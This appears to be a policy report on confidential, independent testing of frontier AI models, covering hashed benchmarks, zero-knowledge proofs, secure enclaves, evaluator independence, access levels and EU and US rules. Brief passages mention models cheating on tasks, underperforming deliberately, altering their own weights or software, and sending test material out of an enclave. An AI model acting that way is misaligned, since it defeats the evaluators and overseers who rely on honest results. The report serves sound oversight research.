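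| Results for each item | Developers can use them for hill-climbing | Usually small | After the items retire |
| Transcripts | They reveal questions and often answers | Can be severe | After the items retire, if harmless |
| The questions and answers | They end the test's use as a secret test | Can be severe | After the items retire, if harmless |

Reviewers can get earlier access to the material in the last three rows under an agreement. Hazardous items such as ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion prompt have to stay secret permanently, so trusted reviewers may be the only outsiders who ever check them.

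An author can replace a hazardous item with a harmless one of the same form when publishing samples. A protocol task might use an ordinary laboratory bacterium in place of a dangerous pathogen. The sample should match the real items in length, tools and kind of error, or readers will misjudge how hard the test is. Someone who has seen the real items should confirm the match.

An author can publish that a model passed 14 of 20 virology tasks, which is enough for a reader to compare with a pass mark. But naming the step where the model outperformed experts could show a malicious user where to ask for help, so the author should first report that detail privately to the developer and the government.

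## Can a test be run without either side seeing the other's secrets?

A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement still reads the test questions, and the developer still receives them if the tested model runs on its servers. Several groups have tried to replace promises of secrecy with mathematics or special hardware.

Bucknall and colleagues call the difficulty a mutual privacy problem, meaning that each side needs something the other wants to keep private. They define it with sets, using m for the model's owner and e for the evaluator. Iₘ and Iₑ contain everything each side knows. Pₘ and Pₑ are the parts each wants to hide from the other. Rₑ is the part of the owner's information that the evaluator needs, and Rₘ is the part of the evaluator's information that the owner needs. There is a mutual privacy problem if

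Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅,

which means that each side's private set has at least one item in common with what the other side needs.

Suppose a government institute wants to test a model on 100 secret virology questions. Prompts alone may not bring out everything the model knows, so the institute also wants to retrain it, as Che and colleagues did, which requires its weights. The developer's security team asks to read every prompt to make sure the institute keeps to the agreed limits.

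| Side | Wants to keep private | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pₘ = {weights, training data} | Rₘ = {prompts, evidence of good security} |
| Institute | Pₑ = {prompts, answer key} | Rₑ = {weights, version number} |

Here the two sides' needs conflict over the weights (Pₘ ∩ Rₑ = {weights}) and the prompts (Pₑ ∩ Rₘ = {prompts}). The version number causes no conflict, because the developer can give each version a label that reveals nothing about it.

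The developer doesn't really need the prompts either, only assurance that the institute is behaving as agreed. Bucknall and colleagues count such assurances as information too. If something else could provide that assurance, half of the conflict would disappear. A neutral third party that sees everything could do this, but developers would have to give up some control and trust an outsider with their weights.

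### Publishing scrambled answers

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing a test's questions and hiding only the answers. The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody has a practical way to turn the string back into the text. Websites store passwords in this form. A hashmark is a benchmark made as follows:

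1. Several experts write questions and answers. Each expert hashes every answer together with its question and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they are confident about and hash those answers in the same way.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree. The auditor never sees a readable answer.
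4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer hashes its model's answer to each question and checks whether the two hashes match.

One harmless example is the question "What is the chemical name of aspirin?" The experts answered "acetylsalicylic acid". The four-character hashes in the table are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Model's answer | Hash | Matches the published hash, 7c1e? |
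|---|---|---|
| acetylsalicylic acid | 7c1e | Yes |
| Acetylsalicylic acid | e902 | No, because of the capital letter |
| 2-acetoxybenzoic acid | 4b6d | No, although this is another correct name |
| ibuprofen | 03fa | No |

A question therefore has to specify exactly how to write the answer. Otherwise a capable model will lose points for its spelling and look safer than it is.

The main weakness is guessing. Anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Bricman's main defense is a deliberately slow hash function. With the suggested settings, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute. The table shows the longest time needed to find one answer by trying every possibility.

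| Kind of answer | Possibilities | On one core | On 10,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| One of four choices | 4 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| A chemical from a list of 10,000 | 10,000 | 7 days | 1 minute |
| A 12-digit number | 900 billion | 1.7 million years | 171 years |

Slow hashing might discourage a lone attacker, but an AI company could recover 100 hashed chemical names in under two hours. FrontierMath's very large numerical answers would be much safer than most answers in biology, which tend to come from a fairly short list of plausible names.

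Hashing each answer with its question helps a little, because an attacker then has to hash the same 10,000 chemical names again for each question.

An attacker can also use a model to generate the guesses. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 100 attempts. Hashing all 100 answers takes less than two hours on one core, and the match identifies the correct one. Bricman replies that such a model already contained some of the knowledge. That is true, but the user didn't know which of the 100 answers to believe, and might otherwise have needed a laboratory to find out.

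Anyone can still read the questions, which may draw attention to a dangerous subject. Bricman cites a report that al-Qaeda took up biological weapons only after its enemies kept warning that they were easy to make. One remedy is to add many questions that are less sensitive, so that attackers waste effort on them, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If 10 of 100 questions concern serious dangers, a model could score 90% while getting all 10 of those wrong, or 10% by answering only those correctly. Hiding the answers also isn't enough for a task such as ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion, where the prompt itself is hazardous.

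The biggest problem with using hashmarks to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is that developers score their own models. A developer could report 20% when its model scored 80%, and outsiders could not check. Bricman accepts that hashmarks are only useful to developers who honestly want to know what their models can do.

### Proving a result without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone has a correct answer, or that a computer ran a program correctly, without revealing the secret inputs. For example, suppose a model has to find a number x such that 5ˣ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. It finds the answer, 6, and its developer wants to prove this without revealing the number.

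1. The developer secretly picks a random number from 0 to 21, say 9. It announces the remainder when 5⁹ is divided by 23, which is 11.
2. The checker tosses a coin. On heads, the checker asks for the random number. On tails, the checker asks for the random number plus the answer, minus 22 if the sum is 22 or more.
3. On heads, the developer replies "9", and the checker confirms that 5⁹ leaves a remainder of 11. On tails, the developer replies "15", and the checker confirms that 5¹⁵ leaves the same remainder as 11 × 8, namely 19.

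In any one round the checker sees either 9 or 15 but never both, so the checker can't subtract one from the other to get 6. A developer without the answer can prepare for heads or for tails, but not for both, so it has a 50% chance of getting through a round. Its chance of getting through 20 rounds is less than one in a million. (Real proofs use enormous numbers, since anyone could solve this puzzle by trying all 22 possibilities.)

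*P4Bench*, a paper by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, describes a benchmark built on this idea. The problems are public, but the answers are kept private. A developer submits a proof that its model's answers are correct, and anyone can check the proof without learning the answers. The problems include much larger versions of the puzzle above, and logical formulas that the model has to make true by finding the right combination of true and false values. The proofs are a more advanced kind called zk-SNARKs. In the paper's experiments, the benchmark separated stronger models from weaker ones, and making and checking the proofs remained practical.

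Proofs of this kind show that the developer has the right answer, but not that its model found the answer without help. An ordinary computer program might have solved the problem, or the model might have needed a thousand attempts. A developer that wants a low score can also withhold a proof. The method therefore works much better for a rule-in test, where the developer has to show a success, than for a rule-out test, where outsiders need to know that the model really failed.

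The method also needs problems whose answers a program can check completely. No formula can confirm that a laboratory protocol will work.

A more ambitious proof would cover the entire test, showing that a model with these exact weights answered these questions and got this score. Bricman suggested in 2023 that such proofs might one day stop developers from misreporting results. But whoever produces a zero-knowledge proof needs the inputs, so a developer that produces one for the whole test needs the questions. Bucknall and colleagues found this limitation in two proposals for auditing AI models with zero-knowledge proofs. Both proposals hide the model from the auditor but assume that the developer sees the whole audit.

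### Running the test inside sealed hardware

To keep both the model and the questions secret, the two sides need to combine them somewhere neither can see inside. A secure enclave is hardware that runs a program on data even the machine's owner can't read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use one for AI evaluations.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. The chip also computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list of hashes. This signed list, called an attestation, lets people elsewhere check which software the enclave has loaded. They can build the same software from its public source code, hash it, and compare the hashes.

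An evaluation then goes through these steps:

1. One side rents a machine from a cloud company and starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
2. Both sides request the attestation and check it.
3. If necessary, each side uploads a fake version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
4. Each side sends its real files to the enclave through an encrypted connection. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends the questions and any grading code.
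5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed on, and shuts down.

The review is the hardest step. Encrypted memory doesn't help if the model's code contains an instruction to send the questions to the developer. So the evaluator has to check the code, but the code may reveal trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out the sensitive parts. The software then verifies that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two grids of numbers, which can't send data out of the enclave.

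### The trials in 2024 and 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports the first trial. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran it in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI. Neither side risked real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model whose weights are public, and AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio.

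With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest creating and approving the evaluation. They found the method showed them too much technical detail, and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which wouldn't be acceptable for most commercial models.

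In August 2026 OpenMined and its partners announced the first such evaluations with real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights aren't public. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own.

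AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, and no model had processed them before. They covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute's prompts were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both sets tested how the model responds to harmful requests, so neither test was a dangerous-capability evaluation. The same procedure could protect the questions in one, however.

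According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the replies to its prompts. It gave Google a confidential report, and the partners didn't publish a safety score. The pilot therefore gives the public evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

In their technical report on the pilot, Trask and colleagues don't give the number of prompts, the price or the time taken. They estimate the extra computing at less than 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements of the H100, the chip used in the pilot. They consider computing a smaller obstacle than the legal agreements and the code review, as in 2024.

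They also admit that the pilot fell short of their design. Gemini relies on Google's private code, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have been too large a job. AVERI therefore accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code or confine it to approved functions. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

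These gaps matter because Google owned both the model and the cloud. An enclave protects its users from a dishonest cloud company as long as the chip maker doesn't help that company. AVERI also had to trust code it couldn't read and a verification service run by the company it was testing. The pilot made it very unlikely that Google would record the test prompts by accident, but AVERI couldn't rule out deliberate tampering. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) therefore go too far in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* when they write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The pilot still protected the prompts better than a promise not to keep records would have, because Google would have had to tamper with the system to get them.

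The evaluator could rent the enclave from a different company. In the 2024 trial, the enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation. If Gemini were tested this way, Google would have to load its weights onto a competitor's machines and trust the encryption as much as AVERI did.

### Larger models and trust in the chip maker

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in a 2025 family, ran on a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI published in January 2026, argued that confidential evaluations would need large gains in efficiency to work for frontier models. The pilot didn't test this, because its 5% figure was for one chip and doesn't show what happens when many chips have to exchange encrypted data.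 The 2024 trial's organizers also warned that when a model runs on many chips, the timing of the messages between them might reveal details of the model.

Users also have to trust the companies that make the chips. If the secret numbers in a chip leaked, someone could forge its attestations. Part of the chip's internal software isn't public, so users can't check it. Trask and colleagues point out that this part is the same for every customer, which makes it hard to use against one evaluator.

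Even an honest manufacturer can make mistakes. *Attestable Audits* (2025) lists several kinds of attack that researchers have found against enclaves. In a side-channel attack, for example, the attacker infers secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. Once a flaw becomes known, users can refuse enclaves that run the affected software, but they can't take back questions that have already leaked.

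Two organizations can also compute a result together without trusting a chip maker, by splitting their secrets into random-looking pieces. Suppose they want to add the developer's 7 to the evaluator's 5, keeping only the last two digits of every sum. The developer splits 7 into 61 and 46, which add up to 107, and sends the 46 to the evaluator. The evaluator splits 5 into 88 and 17 and sends the 88 to the developer. The developer adds 61 and 88 and gets 49. The evaluator adds 46 and 17 and gets 63. Together, 49 and 63 make 112, so the answer is 12. Neither side could work out the other's number from the piece it received. (In this tiny example, they could from the answer, but a score on a large test reveals much less.)

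Multiplication takes more messages, and running an AI model takes billions of multiplications. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) measured how long this takes with Llama 2-7B, a small open model, and Lambada, a public language test of 5,153 items. The totals in the table are the paper's time per item multiplied by the number of items.

| Method | Total time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
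| A trusted third party runs the test normally | 4 min 33 s | 26 GB |
| Enclave | 4 min 36 s | 26 GB |
| The two sides compute on split secrets | 17 h 34 min | 199,000 GB |

The enclave took 1% longer than an ordinary run, while computing on split secrets took more than 200 times as long. Computing on split secrets also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, and the most efficient versions assume that both sides follow the procedure honestly. The delay would be far worse for a leading model working on a long task, so using an enclave, which requires trusting the chip maker, is more practical for now.

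### Repeated runs and changed models

A developer can still learn from the results of a test run in an enclave, so the evaluator has to limit the number of runs and how much each result reveals. The enclave makes these limits easier to enforce. The evaluator has to upload its questions and approve the code for each new evaluation, so the developer can't secretly run the test more often than agreed.

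The tested model may also differ from the one the developer releases. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's cars had software that recognized an official test from clues such as steering wheel position and air pressure, then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it knows when a test is taking place and can choose which model to supply.

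An enclave could record a hash of the tested weights, and the developer could later show that its product uses weights with the same hash. But in a dangerous-capability evaluation the hashes will often differ, because evaluators want a version that, unlike the public one, doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Someone then has to verify how the developer made one version from the other. Small updates after release also change the hash, even if they barely affect what the model can do.

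Hiding the test from the developer can also make the result less accurate. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic on an early audit by METR, then called ARC. After reading the final report, Anthropic realized that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behavior if it had known more about their approach. A separate practice set could let the developer help without seeing the real questions. Someone other than the developer also has to check the questions for errors, and Rajore and colleagues want independent auditors to be able to do this.

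### Tests that need a whole network

The 2024 and 2026 trials involved short prompts and replies, but a test like AISI's Zero Energy needs a whole simulated network. To keep such a test secret from the developer, the evaluator would have to put the network inside the enclave along with the model, or connect several enclaves. If the task also needs the internet, the enclave has to allow outside connections, and the agent could send test material out through them.

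Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make security tests safer. They suggest that if a model altered its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop immediately. But the chip hashes software when the software loads, and they also warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had sent out its attestation. An agent might do the same. To catch this, the enclave would need to keep measuring its software during the run and distinguish forbidden changes from the ordinary files that an agent creates while it works.

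Secrecy also makes supervision harder. OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, works by reading the model's reasoning. In a sealed test, the reasoning would reveal the questions, so the developer couldn't be allowed to read it. The evaluator would have to watch the agent for the whole run, which can take many hours. The evaluator should also start the enclave, because only whichever side starts it can switch it off.

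## Who should run the tests, and what makes an evaluator independent?

A secure enclave can hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. But if the developer pays the evaluator, picks the tasks and can block the report, the public still has little reason to trust the result. People often call an evaluator "independent" without saying in what respect. Six questions make the claim easier to check:

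1. *Who pays?* An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason not to upset its client.
2. *Who owns the test?* The owner decides who else may use it. OpenAI owned most of FrontierMath, so Epoch AI needed its permission to share those problems.
3. *Who chooses the tasks?* A developer that wants a low score can leave out the tasks its model would pass.
4. *Who grades the answers?* Grading often takes judgment. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on whether cheating counted as success.
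5. *Who may publish without approval?* A developer that can veto a report can make sure that only good news comes out.
6. *Who can end the arrangement?* An evaluator that can lose its access to a company's models may soften its criticism to keep it.

The answers are mostly in contracts, so a developer and an evaluator could publish them with every result. Adding them up into a score would be misleading, because one bad answer can cancel five good ones. Suppose evaluators test 50 models and find that 10 are dangerous, but the developers can veto reports and block the reports on 5 of those 10. The public sees 45 reports, 5 of them on dangerous models, and concludes that 11% of models are dangerous, when the true share is 20%.

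### Four kinds of evaluator

The table gives typical answers for a developer's own team, a contractor the developer pays, a nonprofit such as METR, and a government institute such as AISI.

| Question | Developer's team | Paid contractor | Nonprofit | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Developer | Developer | Usually donors | Taxpayers |
| Who owns the test? | Usually the developer | Depends on the contract | Usually the nonprofit | Usually the institute |
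| Who chooses the tasks? | Developer | Often both together | Nonprofit | Institute |
| Who grades? | Developer | Contractor | Nonprofit | Institute |
| Who may publish without approval? | Developer | Developer | Nonprofit, except for confidential details | Depends on the government and the agreement |
| Who can end it? | Developer | Either side | Either side | Either side, unless a law guarantees access |

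A developer's own team can start earliest and knows the model best, but it is not independent of the developer in any respect. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves." Putting testers in a separate department from the people who want to release the model may reduce the pressure on the testers, but both departments still have the same chief executive.

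Contractors can supply skills that an AI company lacks, such as experience with pathogens or with breaking into networks. Their main weakness is that they depend on repeat business. Dividing the work of designing and running the tests can help. Under an agreement that Scale AI announced with the US government's AI institute, the government would help create the benchmarks and Scale would run them. But developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute. If nobody else knows which companies took the test, a company can hide a worrying result.

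Donor-funded nonprofits don't need a developer's money, but they still need access to its models. An organization known for testing the newest models would lose much of its influence if a leading company stopped supplying them. METR's review of Anthropic shows the strength and limits of this position, since METR could tell the public about the redactions but couldn't prevent them.

A government institute can work with classified information and keep its tests inside the government. It can also spend months on one test, as AISI did for its December network test. But governments may want their country's AI companies to succeed, or want to use a model's hacking skills themselves. A US scheme would give national security agencies early access to such models, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). An agency that finds a useful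 new form of attack may prefer not to publish it.

Governments also change their priorities. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links ten governments' work on AI testing, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its stated aims include supporting "confident adoption" of AI.

### Three levels of access to the model

An evaluator can be completely independent and still learn very little. Imagine a professor who writes a virology test, pays for it with a university grant, and runs it through an ordinary chatbot subscription. No company can influence the grading or block the paper. But the chatbot refuses many of the questions, and its usage limits keep the sample small. If the model scores 10%, the professor can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The professor can also test the model only after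 its public release.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It proposes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer explains | Time | What the evaluator can detect |
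|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts, read the model's reasoning, switch off filters, and use versions that don't refuse | The model's standing instructions, the dangerous topics in its training data, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Obvious dangers, and a rough upper limit on the model's abilities |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Retrain the model on the evaluator's own data and see how likely it is to choose each word | Tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Abilities that prompts don't bring out, and weaknesses in the safeguards |
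| AL3, "white-box" | Read and change the model's internal activity, and retrain it toward any goal | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance that the other methods miss |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for small updates and low-risk models, AL2 for big jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They consider AL2 clearly within reach for leading companies. When they wrote in January 2026, nobody outside a company had tried white-box evaluation on a closed model.

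Seeing word probabilities helps most with rare answers. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question in 1% of attempts. An evaluator at AL1 who asks 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 300 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. At AL2 the evaluator can read the 1% directly. (This works less well if the model reasons at length first, because the probability of the final word then depends on the reasoning.)

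Retraining can matter even more. In the unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues, retraining brought back much of the knowledge that prompts couldn't elicit. Even a fully independent evaluator with AL1 would have missed it.

Developers have cut evaluators' time more visibly than any other part of their access. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behavior in AI, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elsewhere they give the time as one week for both that model and Claude Sonnet 4. Either figure is at most a quarter of the 20 business days that even AL1 includes. Evaluators who get three weeks or less can usually use existing tests to find obvious problems, but they don't have time to design new tests or repeat those that failed.

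Long tasks make this worse. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's December network test lasted 42.6 hours. Five full days are enough for two such runs in a row, but not three. The evaluators could run many copies at once, but if the first batch revealed a setup error, they would have time for only one more batch.

Developers can fairly reply that a model may change a good deal in the month before its release, so evaluators who start early may test something different from what the public gets. But evaluators could do the slow work on the early version, then repeat a few important tests on the final one. A week is long enough to repeat them if the tests already work.

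The three levels largely leave out the evaluator's secrets, and deeper access can put more of them at risk. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving access through software that leaves the weights on the developer's servers. This protects the developer, but the evaluator has to send its retraining examples to those servers along with its questions. The examples could show the developer which abilities the evaluator is looking for. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements neglect the evaluator's privacy in particular. Double-blind testing could protect both sides, but its trials so far have used small models and short prompts.

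### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has the most detailed rules on external testing. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, developers can rely on the Code's safety chapter to comply with the Act, and those that don't sign have to show compliance another way.

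The Code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organization that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from the developer's control when it reaches its conclusions. The definition doesn't cover who owns the test or who may publish. It also sets no threshold for financial dependence. A testing firm that gets 1% of its income from a developer would probably qualify and one that gets 60% probably wouldn't, but many firms will fall in between.

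Signatories must test their models themselves and also have such evaluators test them. One of the two exceptions applies if a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. This exception seems reasonable, because there are few qualified evaluators. But a developer could offer poor terms and then report that nobody suitable had applied.

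The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. None of the new model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks may be more than negligibly higher than the old model's. The developer also must not know of any difference that could materially increase the risk.

This exception gives developers a reason to want low scores. Suppose the old model scored 60% on a 100-item biology test and the new one has a true score of 65%. The standard error is nearly 5 points, so the new model has roughly a one-in-six chance of scoring 60% or less by luck. A developer that tested several versions would be more likely to get such a score, although the Code requires it to use a wide safety margin. A saturated benchmark can also hide an increase in danger, because if the old model got every question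 right, no new model can score higher. The Code calls for benchmarks that are "at least state-of-the-art", which should exclude such a test if someone checks the developer's choice.

The access listed in the Code comes close to AL3, but evaluators get it only "as appropriate". The list includes the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues explain that the Code lets "appropriate" mean best current practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and they match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They therefore read the Code as requiring at least AL1, but they admit that it is open to interpretation, and a developer could dispute their reading.

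The Code is clearer about time, giving 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods, so a week is hard to defend for an important new model. It also calls for enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineering help to find bugs and refusals that would make a score too low.

The Code protects the evaluator's test better than the other rules discussed here. Signatories may not store or analyze the inputs or outputs of an external test "without express permission from the evaluators." This lets an evaluator run a secret test on a developer's servers without giving away the questions, though the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply.

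The rule also conflicts with safety monitoring. A developer would need the evaluator's permission to use a monitoring system that reads the model's reasoning, such as OpenAI's, during an external test. An evaluator could agree to automatic monitoring that raises an alarm but keeps no other record.

The European AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and order changes (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The power to request access matters most for independence, because a developer can't simply stop cooperating with an evaluator it dislikes.

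The office needs staff to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The office also has to know when to act. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

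### Standards and American rules

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that evaluators have "sufficient technical access" to assess what they are testing. It also recommends giving them the model's standing instructions and known weaknesses, information about its training, and the developer's own test results. Evaluators should also be able to retrain the model if customers can. Like the Code, AEF-1 doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. The conditions that Charnock and colleagues describe don't address how much of the test the developer can see.

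The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, published its first guide for outside evaluators in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives practical advice on tests that a computer can grade. It advises evaluators to look for cheating in the records of a run, and notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. But it doesn't require developers to protect those questions, and it doesn't say what access an evaluator should get or what makes one independent.

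The guide also leaves out many of the tests that matter most for severe risks. It excludes tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and tasks that need an expert's assessment, so it would not cover AISI's network test or a laboratory trial with beginners.

As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the items to improve the elicitation and keeping 20–30% for the final score. This is hard to do with a small test. With 100 items, about 25 are left for the final score, and the standard error of a 50% score is then 10 points. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items usually matters more. An evaluator with few items would do better to use a separate practice set.

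At a meeting, network members discussed how much evaluators should reveal about their methods. AISI reports that this is still unresolved, because revealing methods can help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest toward requiring outside checks. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026 (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, 2026). The law requires annual independent audits of the safety practices for advanced models (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Auditing safety practices isn't the same as testing a model. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test in its safety policy without finding out whether the tests were any good. A yearly audit can also miss models that are released and replaced between audits. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in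 June 2026, and by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

California passed a transparency law for advanced AI in 2025 and added rules for auditors in September 2026. The new laws create a framework for "independent verification organizations" and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A registry could show who is qualified, but it doesn't by itself require developers to hire an auditor. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes three states' laws on advanced AI, including California's and New York's, as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

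The federal arrangement is voluntary, and the government can't block a release. An executive order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Thirty days is about 21 business days, so a company that offered the full period would match the European figure. In August the White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but by September it hadn't published the document, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore couldn't check who would choose the tasks, who could publish the results, or what happened to the questions.

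A separate federal program, run by the standards agency NIST, is more explicit about keeping its questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program offers independent evaluations on "blind" data, which developers haven't seen. However, the program's purpose is to compare performance, and nothing obliges a company to act on a bad result.

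| Rule | Does it require an outside test? | Does it protect the evaluator's questions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Yes, by restricting what developers store and analyze |
| AEF-1 | No, it sets conditions for tests that take place | The conditions described above don't |
| International network's guide | No | It only advises keeping questions or answers private |
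| Illinois law | It requires a yearly audit of safety practices | Its subject is safety practices, not secret tests |
| California's 2026 laws | They set up a framework and registry for auditors | Their subject is auditors, not secret tests |
| Federal framework | No, it is voluntary | Unknown while the text was unpublished |
| NIST program | No | Yes, through blind test data |

### Should developers or auditors decide what to examine?

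Proposals differ mainly over who should be in charge. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal from AVERI and its partners, would have auditors examine whole companies as well as their models. The auditors would read internal documents, interview staff and choose their own criteria. Currently, developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what becomes public.

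The proposal has four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Charnock and colleagues' levels describe what access an evaluator gets. At AAL-1, the lowest level of assurance, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The proposal recommends this level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all leading developers. The near-term goal for the most advanced ones would be AAL-2, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is possible yet.

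Several of its safeguards match the six questions. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between audit firms and AI companies would have to wait before starting. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. The proposal also calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Developers could, for example, all pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors, so that no developer could reward a favorable report with more work.

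The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) leaves much more to developers. The Forum says outside assessments can complement a company's own tests but not replace them, and developers may bring assessors in "at the times and depths" most likely to give useful results. Assessors should get only the minimum information they need. The Forum values independent methods and recognizes that outsiders can notice risks that a company's staff miss, but it also accepts the developer's own staff as assessors if they are sufficiently separate from the usual testing team. Such staff would not count as independent on at least the questions of who pays and who can end the arrangement.

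Both groups have an interest in the outcome. The Forum represents the companies whose models would be tested, and several contributors to the auditing proposal work at organizations that might do the testing, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research. The Forum is right that a developer often knows best when a model is ready for testing. That is a reason to consult the developer about timing, but not to let it decide whether a test takes place.

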